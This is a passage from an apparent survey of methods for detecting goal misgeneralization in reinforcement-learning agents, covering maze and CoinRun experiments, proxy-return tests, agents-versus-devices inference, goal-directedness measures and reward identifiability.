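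Levels like A are too rare to have distorted the published averages much. About 7 per cent of mazes with randomly placed cheese, or roughly 18 in a set of 256, have no solution. These levels would matter more if a teacher applied the test to one level at a time, because it would misjudge every one of them.

On levels B and D, the cheese is in the corner, so the true and proxy returns are always equal. The zero on B suggests a lack of skill, because a competent mouse would have reached the corner under either goal. But even a competent mouse would score zero on both returns if walls sealed off the corner. This happens on about 18 per cent of the ordinary levels, so a perfect agent would average only about 0.82 across the ordinary levels.

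### Results in three environments

In Cheese in the Corner and Cheese on a Dish, agents from every training method earned high returns on non-distinguishing levels, regardless of the mix of levels in training. As distinguishing levels became rarer in training, the true return on them eventually fell and the proxy return rose. The agents that missed the cheese still reached the corner or the dish, which is the pattern expected from goal misgeneralization.

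The returns are easier to interpret in Cheese on a Dish than in Cheese in the Corner, where the mouse can earn both rewards in one episode. In Cheese on a Dish, an episode ends when the mouse reaches either object, so the mouse can earn only one reward if the cheese and the dish are on different squares. Without discounting, a true return of 0.2 and a proxy return of 0.7 would then mean that the mouse reached neither object in 10 per cent of episodes.

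Keys and Chests has no obvious proxy reward. A designer could give 1−η for each key and η for each chest, with η between 0 and 1, but every value of η defines a different goal, and values near 1 define almost the true goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead recorded the average number of keys the mouse was carrying. A distinguishing level has only three chests, so a mouse carrying more than three keys has collected more than it can use. The average also moved in the opposite direction to the true return.

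The number of keys carried is a rougher measure than a proxy return. The mouse picks up a key by walking over it, so a mouse wandering aimlessly could collect a large surplus. The average can also understate deliberate over-collection, because it includes the early steps when the mouse has few keys. A mouse that steadily gathered five keys before opening anything would average only about 2.5 up to that point. The high returns on ordinary levels make aimless wandering an unlikely explanation for the results, but the key count doesn't rule it out.

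The exception to those high returns was in Keys and Chests, where agents that trained only on distinguishing levels did worse on non-distinguishing ones. Abdel Sadek and colleagues explain that these agents had never seen a level with few keys and many chests. They may have lacked the skill to manage scarce keys, or they may have learned a different wrong goal, such as heading for chests and assuming they would have enough keys. The number of keys they carried on distinguishing levels doesn't show which happened. The skill check assumes that an agent has seen plenty of levels like those in the non-distinguishing set, and these agents had not.

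### Coins, deaths and accidents

Langosco and colleagues had earlier applied a similar test to CoinRun, but counted outcomes instead of averaging returns. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the original game, in which only the coin earns a reward. A level ends when the agent collects the coin, dies or runs out of its 1,000 steps. Since both kinds of failure earn zero, the researchers had to record separately where each agent ended up.

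They trained a series of agents with different shares of randomly placed coins and counted two outcomes:

- **Capability failure:** the agent died or got stuck, reaching neither the coin nor the end. They counted this on the training levels, where the coin was usually at the end.
- **Goal misgeneralization:** the agent reached the end but missed the coin. They counted this on test levels with randomly placed coins.

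It makes sense to count capability failures and goal misgeneralization on different levels. Dying on the way to a coin at the end of a level shows a lack of skill, whichever goal the agent has. An agent that reaches the end of a test level, where the coin is elsewhere, has shown that it can get past the obstacles. But neither count includes agents that die on test levels, and adding the two rates doesn't give a meaningful total.

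An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes, so Langosco and colleagues measured how often an agent would collect a coin it could not see. Even the agents that had always trained with the coin at the end missed it less often than this baseline predicts, so seeing the coin may have affected them slightly. When just 2 per cent of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agents pursued the coin much more reliably, and larger shares helped further. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with every training coin placed somewhere in the rightmost fifth of the level, and that was enough for the agent to cope with coins anywhere.

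Without a baseline for accidental success, an agent pursuing the wrong goal can appear partly successful. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in *CoinRun* with the coin always at the end of the level, then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin placed at random. The agent collected the coin on 59.13 per cent of them, but a policy that switched at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right collected it on 55.50 per cent.

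The difference of 3.63 percentage points is too large to be chance, since the sampling error on 50,000 levels is only about 0.2 points. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent plausibly did better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. Their baseline can't confirm this, because the simple policy is less skilled than the agent and also doesn't pursue the coin. Making the coin invisible is a better control because it removes only the agent's view of the coin and leaves its skill unchanged. Armstrong and colleagues also watched the agent run past the coin, then jump against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

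### Mapping the return square by square

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the mouse with the cheese on 122 different squares of one maze. They drew heat maps that colour each square by the mouse's average return with the cheese there, because an average over 256 mazes doesn't show where the cheese was when the mouse missed it. The mouse generally found the cheese on more squares with better training methods or more distinguishing levels in training. Some maps still had blind spots, which are squares where the mouse missed the cheese although it found it elsewhere.

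The maps show only the true return, so they don't explain the blind spots. The mouse may have gone to the corner, it may have got lost, or walls may have enclosed the cheese. Enclosed squares are the easiest to identify, because every agent's map would have a blind spot there. Mapping the proxy return as well would help explain the rest. If the mouse still reached the corner when the cheese was on a blind spot, it more likely had the wrong goal, and if it reached neither, it more likely lacked skill.

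Bright squares can be misleading too. A mouse that always takes the same route to the corner collects any cheese on that route, so its map would show a bright trail from the starting square to the corner and little else. The invisible coin in CoinRun measures the same kind of accidental success. Such a trail would be evidence of a wrong goal even though every square on it has a high return.

### The proxy goal is a guess

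The researchers knew what to measure because they had built the proxy goals into these environments. In a less artificial environment, a designer would have to guess the proxy goal. Suppose a mouse has learned to go to the nearest dead end, and dead ends in training usually led to the corner. On new levels it would rarely reach the cheese or the corner, and a designer measuring visits to the corner would conclude that it had got lost. A low proxy return is therefore evidence against only the proxy goal that was measured.

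A high proxy return is also ambiguous, because several goals can lead to the same behaviour. Langosco and colleagues acknowledged that other goals might explain what their agents did. An agent that runs to the end of a CoinRun level could be trying to move right or to reach the wall, and both count as goal misgeneralization in their test. They needed a separate experiment with a permeable wall to distinguish the two goals. This ambiguity may not matter much to a teacher, since a level with the coin away from the end would discourage either goal. It matters more to someone predicting what the agent will do in a new environment.

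Brown and Young tested many pairs of objects to avoid committing to one proxy goal. They also discarded any maze with an unreachable open square, so level A could not occur in their experiment.

### Averages can hide mixed cases

Suppose two mice each make 100 attempts on solvable distinguishing levels in Cheese in the Corner. The table shows how many of each mouse's attempts had each outcome.

| Outcome | Divided mouse | Unreliable mouse |
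|---|---|---|
| Cheese only | 50 | 0 |
| Corner only | 50 | 0 |
| Corner, then cheese | 0 | 50 |
| Neither | 0 | 50 |
| **Average true return** | **0.5** | **0.5** |
| **Average proxy return** | **0.5** | **0.5** |

Suppose one mouse goes to the cheese in half its attempts and to the corner in the other half. A second mouse gets lost half the time and otherwise visits the corner on its way to the cheese. The two mice have the same average true return (from the cheese) and the same average proxy return (from the corner), but they need different training. Recording both rewards for each attempt would distinguish them. Langosco and colleagues did something similar when they counted the attempts in which the agent reached the end without the coin.

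Averaging over training runs can cause the same confusion. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained eight agents for each configuration of Cheese in the Corner and plotted the mean. If four always went to the cheese and the other four to the corner, both mean returns would again be about 0.5, even though no agent had mixed goals.

### The corner may be easier to reach than the cheese

A high proxy return, which the test uses as evidence of skill, shows that the mouse can reach the corner. A high return on non-distinguishing levels shows the same thing, because the cheese is in the corner there too. Neither shows that the mouse could navigate to cheese in the middle of the maze. It might have learned a crude rule, such as moving up or left whenever it can, that often takes it to the corner but would be useless for reaching other squares.

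The test can therefore identify goal misgeneralization as Langosco and colleagues define it, but not under Shah and colleagues' stricter definition, because it doesn't measure whether the agent is capable of the intended task. This problem isn't rare. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxy goals that are easier than the true one because they depend on simpler features or bring more frequent rewards. In Keys and Chests, the proxy goal is easier by design, since collecting a key is only the first step in opening a chest.

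Cheese on a Dish is a better test in this respect. The dish can be anywhere in the maze, so a mouse that reliably reaches it can probably navigate to the cheese as well. But the extra grids make the dish stand out, so a mouse might walk past the cheese because it never learned to notice it. It isn't obvious whether to call that a wrong goal or a missing skill. Agents that trained entirely on distinguishing levels did learn to find the cheese, so the network can learn to recognize it, but a dish-seeking mouse may not have done so.

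### When an agent gets stuck

*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (Marton, 2026) reports a case of goal misgeneralization that others might call a capability failure. The case first appeared in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024). The agent's policy was a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no questions about the three-by-three block of squares the agent could see. The agent trained on DistShift, a Minigrid level where the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava was always in the same place.

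The agent solved the level consistently, but its tree contained little more than rules for keeping an empty square on the left, which made it follow the wall, and for avoiding lava. When Marton moved the goal and the lava to random positions, the agent got stuck. It succeeded after retraining on randomized levels. Marton concluded that the original agent had learned robust skills but an unintended goal.

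There is a good case for calling this a capability failure instead. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues counted getting stuck before the end as a capability failure. They also argue that goal misgeneralization requires training varied enough to teach robust skills, since otherwise agents tend to memorize simple sequences of actions, but DistShift repeated a single layout. The agent would also fall far short of the standard in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026), under which a robustly capable agent acts optimally after any change to its environment. That standard is too strict for most trained agents, but this one had trouble after moderate changes to a small grid.

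Measuring a proxy return would help only if people agreed on the proxy goal. Suppose it is to reach the top right corner. An agent described as "stuck" could have followed the wall to that corner and stayed there after the goal moved, in which case its proxy return is high and Marton's label fits. It could also have been stopped by lava on the way, in which case both returns are low and the result looks like a capability failure.

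Now suppose the proxy goal is to follow the wall. The agent would score well on this proxy in both cases, but that is weak evidence that it is pursuing the goal, because any behaviour, however inept, gets a perfect score under a reward written to match it. A designer should therefore choose a proxy goal that an incompetent agent would fail to achieve, and choose it before seeing the test results.

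A wrong goal can also cause an agent to get stuck. Armstrong and colleagues describe a CoinRun level where monsters blocked the way to the right and the agent stayed on the left, reaching neither the coin nor the end. Another agent, which they had trained to seek the coin, jumped straight to it before the monsters came near. They think the first agent stayed back because it was trying to get past the monsters, which a coin-seeking agent didn't need to do. If so, counting every stuck agent as incompetent would misclassify the first agent.

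The successful retraining doesn't show whether the agent in the DistShift case had a wrong goal or lacked skills, because practice on varied levels can fix either. The tree is more informative, because Marton could see from its rules that the agent would have trouble if the goal moved, without running any test levels or guessing a proxy goal.

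## Inferring what goal the agent pursued

The paired-return test requires a guess about which wrong goal the agent pursued. Even without a guess, the agent's path is evidence of where it was heading. Several methods use this evidence to compare many possible goals at once, and some also allow for the possibility that the agent had no goal.

### Agents and devices

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished between predicting what a thing will do from its physical workings, as we do with a falling stone, and predicting it by treating the thing as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turned this distinction into a calculation. Their *devices* follow rules that map an observation directly to an action, such as turning right at a wall. Their *agents* take the best route to a goal, apart from some mistakes. Both descriptions can fit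 the same path, so the method compares how probable the path is under each.

For a path τ, the two probabilities are

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) × prior(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) × prior(d),

where R ranges over possible goals and d over possible rules. Each sum is a *mixture*, an average over all explanations of one kind, weighted by how plausible each was beforehand. If agents and devices are equally likely at the outset, Bayes' rule gives

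P(agent | τ) = p_agent(τ) / (p_agent(τ) + p_device(τ)).

The agents in the mixture choose a best move with probability 1−ε and some other move otherwise. The calculation averages over every ε from 0 to 1, so it allows for agents that make mistakes. In one of Orseau and colleagues' examples, a triangle on a grid took 66 steps to reach a balloon it could have reached in 36, and the agent description still explained its path better.

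The same probabilities rank the goals against one another:

P(R | τ) ∝ p(τ | R) × prior(R).

For the mouse, the candidate goals could be the cheese, the corner and every other open square. The designer doesn't have to pick one in advance, but the list has to include the goal the mouse actually pursued.

Langosco and colleagues based their formal definition of goal misgeneralization on this method. A policy meets the definition if it gets low reward in the new environment and p_agent is greater than p_device on average over the paths it takes there.

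### The gridworld test

Langosco and colleagues checked the definition on a 20-by-20 grid. They generated paths to imitate four kinds of behaviour, rather than training agents. The candidate goals were each accessible square, plus the actual goal wherever it was. The table gives the negative logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means a better explanation.

| Behaviour | Path | Agent | Device | Published P(agent) |
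|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success in training | Shortest route to the goal on its usual square | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | Shortest route to the usual square after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | Random moves, unless the path meets a memorized route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust success | Shortest route to the goal, wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

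A gap of x between the two numbers means odds of e^x to 1. For goal misgeneralization the gap is 15.9, so the odds are about 8 million to 1 in favour of an agent. For the capability failure the gap is 3 in the other direction, so the odds are about 20 to 1 in favour of a device, and P(agent) = 1/(1+e³) ≈ 0.047. The published 0.0674 corresponds to a gap of 2.63 rather than 3, which is possible because 72 and 69 are rounded.

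The method separates goal misgeneralization from capability failure here, but it gives goal misgeneralization and robust success the same P(agent). Separating those two requires either the low reward or the ranking of goals. On the four earlier example levels, the mouse that gets lost on level B would probably look like a device, and the mouse that walks to the corner would look like an agent on both level C and the unsolvable level A.

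The evidence for the capability failure is also weaker than the label "device" suggests. Fifty random choices among four moves have a negative log probability of 50 × ln 4 ≈ 69.3, so the device mixture fitted the path about as well as chance would. The result shows little more than that no listed goal fitted, and a mouse pursuing an unlisted goal could be classified the same way.

Listing more goals takes more computation, because the method has to work out the best actions for each one separately. That is easy with 400 squares. But if a goal can be any combination of ten kinds of object, there are 1,024 possible goals, and more if preferences can differ in strength. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that defining a useful prior over goals is generally hard and that the computation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

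### Habits that look like goals

Under Orseau and colleagues' formulas, the answer can depend heavily on the layout and the list of goals. Suppose the mouse walks ten steps to the empty corner and has exactly one best move at each step. If its goal is the corner, the path has probability 1/11 after averaging over ε. With 100 equally likely goals, p_agent is therefore about 1/1,100.

In Orseau and colleagues' experiments, a device chooses its next move from its last move and the kind of square in front of it. On a straight walk to the left, it makes all ten moves in the same situation, having just moved left and seeing an empty square ahead, so p_device is 1/286. If a wall forces a turn every two steps, the moves come from four situations and p_device falls to 1/35,000.

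| Walk to the corner | Goals on the list | p_agent | p_device | P(agent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 100 | 1/1,100 | 1/286 | 0.21 |
| Straight | 4 | 1/44 | 1/286 | 0.87 |
| Winding | 100 | 1/1,100 | 1/35,000 | 0.97 |

The mouse has the same goal in all three rows. A straight corridor is a poor test because "keep going left" explains the walk about as well as any goal could. Shortening the list from 100 goals to 4 reverses the conclusion without any new evidence about the mouse. Orseau and colleagues accept that the conclusion depends on the list, and they call their probability subjective because it reflects what the observer already knows.

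Wall-following is a harder case. When the triangle turned at each wall, its path had a negative log probability of 20.1 as a device and 45.6 as an agent. The rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right" explains the path more simply than a desire to avoid walls, though Orseau and colleagues acknowledge the temptation to describe it that way. By this standard, Marton's wall-following decision tree would probably count as a device, which supports calling its failure on the changed level a capability failure. But the list of possible goals contained only four coloured balloons. The comparison could have been much closer if the list had included "stay next to a wall".

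Switching goals can also make a capable agent look like a device. In another example, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The negative log probability was 92.1 for agents with a single fixed goal, 64.5 for devices and 30.3 for agents that could switch goals. Langosco and colleagues left out the option to switch, so their version might count a mouse that visited the corner and then fetched the cheese as a device, even if it navigated perfectly.

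### Giving the agent a choice

A designer can also change the environment so that rival goals require different actions. Langosco and colleagues used a permeable wall in CoinRun to distinguish between two goals, moving right and reaching the end wall. An agent seeking the wall should have stopped at it or returned to it, but theirs went through all 114 times.

The agent went through the wall in all 114 cases, so it is unlikely to stop there more than about 3 per cent of the time. This is strong evidence that the wall was not the policy's goal. It is weaker evidence that moving right is a goal and not a habit, because an agent that had only learned to press right whenever the way was clear would also have gone through the wall. The best evidence against a crude habit is that the agent got past enemies and obstacles on the way.

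Their other choice experiment used a maze in which the reward was always a yellow diagonal line. After training, they put the agent in mazes with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, so it could follow either the colour or the shape. It went for the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, and occasionally got stuck in a corner.

Langosco and colleagues excluded trials in which the agent had to pass through the line to reach the yellow gem, because even an agent seeking the gem would have touched the line first. They don't mention excluding mazes where the gem blocked the way to the line. In those mazes, an agent seeking the line would have touched the gem first, so the 89 per cent figure may slightly overstate the agent's preference for yellow.

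Whether this was goal misgeneralization depends on what the designers wanted. The training reward never distinguished between "yellow things" and "diagonal lines", and the experiment shows just which of the two the agent learned to pursue. It learned to pursue yellow things, which was the wrong goal only if the designers wanted lines.

### Preferences among 24 objects

One choice between a gem and a line is weak evidence of what the agent would do with a blue ring. Brown and Young tested many more choices by combining four colours and six shapes into 24 objects, which form 276 pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with each pair, or 27,600 in all. An episode could last 200 steps, so testing one agent took up to 5.5 million steps, compared with 3 million for each stage of its training.

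Under their preference scores, the probability of choosing object A over object B is

1 / (1 + e^−(score(A) − score(B))).

The fitted scores also predict choices between pairs outside the data. If an agent prefers A to B 73 per cent of the time, and B to C equally often, each gap in score is 1. The gap between A and C is then 2, so the agent should choose A over C 88 per cent of the time. If it preferred C to A, its choices would contradict the scores.

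The scores correctly predicted 89.73 per cent of the preferences in pairs left out of the fitting, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The preferences were therefore quite consistent, including those involving a colour and two shapes absent from training. This doesn't prove that the agents had goals in any rich sense, because a simple tendency to move towards red patches would also produce consistent scores. The difference between such a tendency and a richer goal may not matter much for predicting where an agent will go on a new level.

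The results are also a reason not to assume which feature an agent will follow. Shape generally influenced the agents more than colour did in Brown and Young's mazes, whereas colour mattered more in the choice between the gem and the line. Agents also kept preferences from a first stage of training after a second stage with a different goal. A list of candidate goals should therefore include things the agent was rewarded for earlier, even if its latest training no longer rewards them.

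Brown and Young predicted preferences from the training history alone. Their model has 57 parameters shared across 298 agents, and a version fitted only to agents with one stage of training also predicted the preferences of agents with two stages. Such a model could supply the prior over goals that the agents-and-devices method lacks, though nobody appears to have combined the two. All the agents used the same network design, learning algorithm and type of maze, with one training run for each history, so it is unclear how well the model would generalize to other setups.

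### When the agent reaches neither object

Brown and Young's separate count of episodes in which the agent reached neither object matters because a preference between two objects doesn't show how reliably the agent reaches either. Here are two invented agents in 100 episodes each:

| | Ring first | Diamond first | Neither | Ring's share when it reached one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable agent | 60 | 30 | 10 | 67% |
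| Unreliable agent | 10 | 5 | 85 | 67% |

Only the "neither" column distinguishes the two agents. The first clearly has the skill to reach objects and prefers the ring. The second shows a similar preference when it reaches an object, but it rarely does, so it may have trouble navigating.

An agent that often reaches neither object may be an excellent navigator that isn't pursuing rings or diamonds. For example, it may have learned to go to the corner. It may also be unable to recognize an unfamiliar shape. A low "neither" count can mislead too, because an agent that wanders for 200 steps in an eight-by-eight maze will sometimes bump into one of the objects by accident. Over many mazes, a wandering agent should reach each object about equally often, so a strong preference for one object together with a low "neither" count is better evidence of purpose than either alone.

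Brown and Young's predictive model treats "neither" as an option with a value of zero. If an object of value v is alone in the maze, the probability that the agent reaches it is

e^v / (1 + e^v).

Suppose one agent always heads for the object but gets lost in a fifth of the mazes, while another never gets lost but ignores the object a fifth of the time. Both reach it in 80 per cent of episodes, so both get v = ln 4 ≈ 1.39. The model can predict both agents' success equally well, but v combines how much an agent favours the object with how well it navigates.

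A control could partly separate the two. If the same agent reliably reached its original training goal from the same starting squares in the same mazes, it is less likely to have missed both new objects because it got lost, though it may still have failed to recognize them.

### Measuring goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) proposed a measure of how strongly behaviour points to a given goal. It is based on how much better one can predict an agent's actions by assuming that it pursues the goal than by assuming that it acts at random. To avoid assuming perfect skill, they consider every level of success that an agent could achieve. For each level they take the most random policy that reaches it, and they use whichever of these policies predicts the actions best. They call the measure maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) because these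 policies maximise entropy, a measure of randomness.

Their example is a mouse that must go left or right, with cheese on one side or the other. If it goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best prediction also gives the cheese a probability of 0.8. The average log probability of the mouse's moves is then

0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50.

Random guessing gives ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69, so MEG is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two moves.

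Adding a corner on the left shows how the measure could help with goal misgeneralization. If the cheese is equally often on the left and on the right, a mouse that always goes left scores 0.69 for the corner and 0 for the cheese. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores the reverse. One that moves at random scores 0 for both.

This works only if the cheese appears on both sides. If it is always on the right, a mouse that always goes left scores 0.69 for the cheese too, because MEG is as high for reliably avoiding a goal as for reliably reaching it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that making the score negative when the agent does worse than random behaviour could correct this. Anyone using MEG to look for a wrong goal would need that correction.

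The measure also doesn't separate skill from preference. The score of 0.19 could come from a mouse that always wants the cheese but misjudges its direction one time in five, or from one that always sees where the cheese is but sometimes doesn't want it. In their first experiment, on a small grid with a cliff, MacDermott and colleagues made the best policy take random actions more and more often. The policy's MEG fell towards zero, although one could say that its goal had stayed the same and its skill had declined.

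When the goal is unknown, MEG can search a class of goals for the one that best predicts the behaviour, but the goal it finds may be too narrow. In another experiment on the same grid, the researchers enlarged the rewarded area from one square to as many as four. The best policy always went to the nearest rewarded squares, so it looked strongly directed at those squares alone. In the cheese maze, a mouse with the right goal might similarly appear to want only the cheese squares nearest its usual starting place. Moving the starting place would help show whether it wants only those squares.

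The observer also has to choose which features a goal can depend on. Under a flexible enough class of goals, any deterministic policy gets the highest possible score for "performing exactly these actions", which explains nothing. If the observer leaves out the feature that the agent cares about, the score may be misleadingly low. MacDermott and colleagues therefore describe MEG as measuring the evidence that the chosen features provide, and they warn that an agent may have goals even without such evidence. The calculation also requires running other policies in the environment and may be intractable in complex environments.

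MacDermott and colleagues prove that MEG is zero for anything the agent can't affect, so on an unsolvable level like level A, it is zero for the cheese whatever the mouse does. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) point out in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that zero is then also the highest possible score, so every behaviour is equally directed at the cheese. A score of zero on level A is therefore no evidence that the mouse is ignoring the cheese.

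Rajcic and Søgaard also object that goals have no natural level of detail. A mouse that eats the cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or to stop being hungry, and the observer's formal model determines which of these the measure can detect. They conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. This is a good argument against inferring a single true goal from a score. It matters less to a teacher choosing levels, who mostly needs to know whether the mouse will follow the cheese to a new location, because several descriptions of the goal lead to the same prediction.

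### Where failed paths end

Another way to avoid naming a proxy goal is to start the agent on every square and see where it ends up. *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (Dash, 2026) did this with agents that received a target square as part of their input. After training, each agent always took the action it rated highest, so every square led to exactly one next square. Drawing these steps as arrows gives a *functional graph*. Since the grid is finite, every path eventually reaches the target, stops on another square or enters a loop. Dash calls these end points *attractors*, and the squares that lead to one are its *basin*.

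Dash trained 20 agents in each of five settings and drew a graph for every agent and target, 7,760 in total.

| Type of graph | Share | Average success rate | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-dominant | 17.4% | 0.94 | At least three quarters of squares lead to the target |
| Competitor-dominated | 54.1% | 0.07 | At least half lead to one other attractor |
| Fragmented | 24.5% | 0.24 | Paths split among several attractors |
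| Partial | 4.0% | 0.55 | None of the other patterns |

A mouse that always goes to the corner would produce a competitor-dominated graph, in which arrows from nearly every square lead to the corner. A mouse that gets lost in different places would produce a fragmented graph. Because the maps show the end point without anyone having to name it first, they could suggest a wrong goal that nobody had thought of.

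But a shared end point isn't necessarily a goal. Dash's agents had only 500 training episodes and often performed poorly. Dash treats the competing attractors as a type of failure and doesn't claim that the agents were seeking them. An agent could be stuck on a square because it keeps walking into a wall there. One could test this by moving the target and rearranging the walls. If the agent still ends up in the corner after both changes, and takes short routes there, the corner looks much more like a goal than an end point that disappears when a particular wall is moved.

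The method also offers a check that takes little computation, *local goal support*, which is the fraction of squares neighbouring the target from which the agent's next step is onto the target. If it is zero, the agent can't reach the target from anywhere else, because the last step must start from one of those neighbours. In the main setting, flagging targets with support of 0.5 or less caught 93 per cent of the targets with success rates below 25 per cent, and 92 per cent of the flagged targets had success rates that low.

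Low support doesn't explain the failure, though. A mouse heading for the corner steps onto the cheese from a neighbouring square only if the cheese is on its route, so its support would usually be low. A mouse that gets confused near the cheese could have the same support.

The graph is easy to draw on a small grid, where the agent needs to choose only one action per square. It is much harder to draw when positions are continuous, the agent has memory, or images rarely repeat. The graph also leaves out randomness, so an agent that normally makes occasional random moves might escape from a loop that looks permanent on the graph.

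### Goals that behaviour can't separate

Researchers in *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers rewards from behaviour, have studied the limits of such tests for longer. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) distinguish two reasons why behaviour may not reveal the reward. The first is that different rewards can describe the same preferences. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change which policy is best. The second is that rewards expressing different preferences can call for the same behaviour in the environments observed so far.

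Better experiments can remove the second kind of ambiguity. Amin and Singh prove that an observer who can freely choose how actions move the agent between states needs only a small, logarithmically growing number of environments to identify the reward as fully as possible. If the observer's choice is limited, repeatedly picking the environment expected to be most informative is close to the best strategy. For the mouse, that environment would be a distinguishing level.

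*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) reaches a similar result for agents whose objective includes a bonus for acting randomly. An observer can recover such an agent's reward up to a constant if the agent acts in sufficiently different environments or with two different discount factors.

If the simulator can't produce a level that separates two goals, testing in it can't show which one the agent pursues. Friedl and colleagues call a set of training conditions ambiguous when two goals have the same optimal policies in all of them. They prove that a training method that is indifferent between equally capable agents may produce one that pursues the wrong goal elsewhere. The proof doesn't establish how often this happens, and real training methods do favour some goals over others. But an observer who sees only optimal behaviour under those conditions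 still can't tell the two goals apart, because both predict that behaviour equally well.

The agent's beliefs add another uncertainty. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), Bellot, Richens and Everitt prove that, even for a competent agent guided by a model of the world, behaviour in one environment generally only narrows down what it will do in another. They describe a medical system that chooses between two treatments. Two models of the disease fit everything the system has observed but favour opposite treatments once patients also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. An outsider who knows the system's goal still can't tell which treatment it will choose.

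A mouse that sees only nearby squares could have the same problem. If the cheese has always been in the corner, a mouse that wants cheese will sensibly look there first, and its path will look like that of a mouse that wants the corner. The difference may appear only after it arrives, when a mouse that wants cheese should start searching elsewhere and one that wants the corner has no reason to leave. A test that ends the episode at the corner would miss the difference.

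Amin and Singh's solution assumes that the agent acts optimally. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider what happens when the observer doesn't know how competent the agent is. They split behaviour into a reward and a *planner*, which turns the reward into actions. For a mouse that always goes to the corner, at least three combinations fit perfectly:

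| Reward | Planner |
|---|---|
| Favours the corner | Competently seeks reward |
| Penalizes the corner | Competently does the opposite of what the reward favours |
| Favours the cheese | Goes to the corner whatever the reward is |

The top row is goal misgeneralization, and the bottom row is a mouse that has the right goal but can't act on it. Testing more levels doesn't help, because each combination can reproduce the mouse's behaviour on all of them. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't reliably help either. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that some of the absurd combinations are among the simplest, and that reversing both the reward and the planner barely complicates the explanation. This part of their argument depends on a reasonable language for measuring simplicity, and they acknowledge that defining "reasonable" is an open problem.

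Their result is about inferring human preferences, but it applies to any behaviour. The methods above avoid the problem by making assumptions about competence. The agents in Orseau and colleagues' mixture make mistakes at random, so a mouse that goes straight to the corner on every level can't be a cheese-seeker making repeated mistakes. This assumption is usually sensible, but it would fail for a mouse that wanted the cheese and consistently misread the map in a way that led it to the corner. These methods would classify that mouse as a skilled agent with the wrong goal, and finding the error would take separate evidence of whether it could have reached the cheese.

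## Checking whether the agent could have done the task

A mouse that walks straight to the empty corner may have the wrong goal, but it might not have been able to reach the cheese even with the right one. To find out, a designer has to check whether any agent could solve the level and, if so, whether this agent could.

### The capability condition

Shah and colleagues count a failure as goal misgeneralization only if the agent is capable of the intended task. They call an agent capable if a developer could tune it to do the task well in the new setting, and do so quickly compared with training it from scratch. For the mouse, tuning would mean a little more training.

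Shah and colleagues adapted this idea from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which requires the tuning to draw on latent abilities "rather than adding new capabilities". That paper also counts an agent as having a skill if it succeeds at a second task that requires that skill. They call their version provisional and give no figure for "quickly".

Shah and colleagues illustrate the capability condition with an assistant that books flights. It rates each flight on price, number of stops and whether it flies at night, and multiplies each feature by a weight. They treat changing the weights as quick tuning, so the assistant is capable of choosing the most expensive flight. It is not capable of choosing the option with the fewest daytime flights, because it has no feature for the number of daytime flights.

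Suppose an assistant books trips for a traveller who wants the fewest daytime flights, and in training the cheapest option always had the fewest. Later the cheapest option no longer has the fewest, but the assistant keeps booking it. Under Langosco and colleagues' definition, which has no capability condition, this is goal misgeneralization. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, it is a capability failure, as in the earlier case of the mouse and the unfamiliar door.

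Shah and colleagues, who don't report tuning the agents in their own examples, looked for clear capabilities that an agent "visibly retains" in the new setting. The agent that followed the anti-expert, for instance, still got around obstacles. But once its partner was misleading it, it also had to work out the right order of spheres from rewards and penalties. Following the partner doesn't show that it could do this, and an agent that had learned mainly by copying might not have been able to. The example fits Langosco and colleagues' definition more clearly than Shah and colleagues' own.

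### Can any agent solve the level?

In a small maze, a shortest-path solver can determine exactly whether the agent could have reached the goal. Where no solver exists, a trained classifier can predict which levels are solvable. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* describes such a *feasibility classifier* for tasks in which the agent must stay out of danger indefinitely. In one example, a car must not hit the car in front. Its braking strength and closing speed vary, and in some conditions no driver could avoid a crash.

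If the simulator is deterministic, one safe run proves that the conditions are feasible, but a crash doesn't prove that they are infeasible, because a better driver might have avoided it.

The method, Feasibility-Guided Exploration (FGE), therefore trains its classifier on two kinds of example. A share α comes from conditions that the agent has handled safely at some point in training, which FGE always labels feasible. The rest come from recent attempts, labelled by their outcome. For a level θ, the ideal classifier's output is

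[α s(θ) + (1−α) p(θ) r(θ)] / [α s(θ) + (1−α) r(θ)],

where s(θ) is how often the level appears among the solved examples, r(θ) is how often it appears among recent attempts, and p(θ) is the agent's current success rate. A threshold turns the output into a yes or no.

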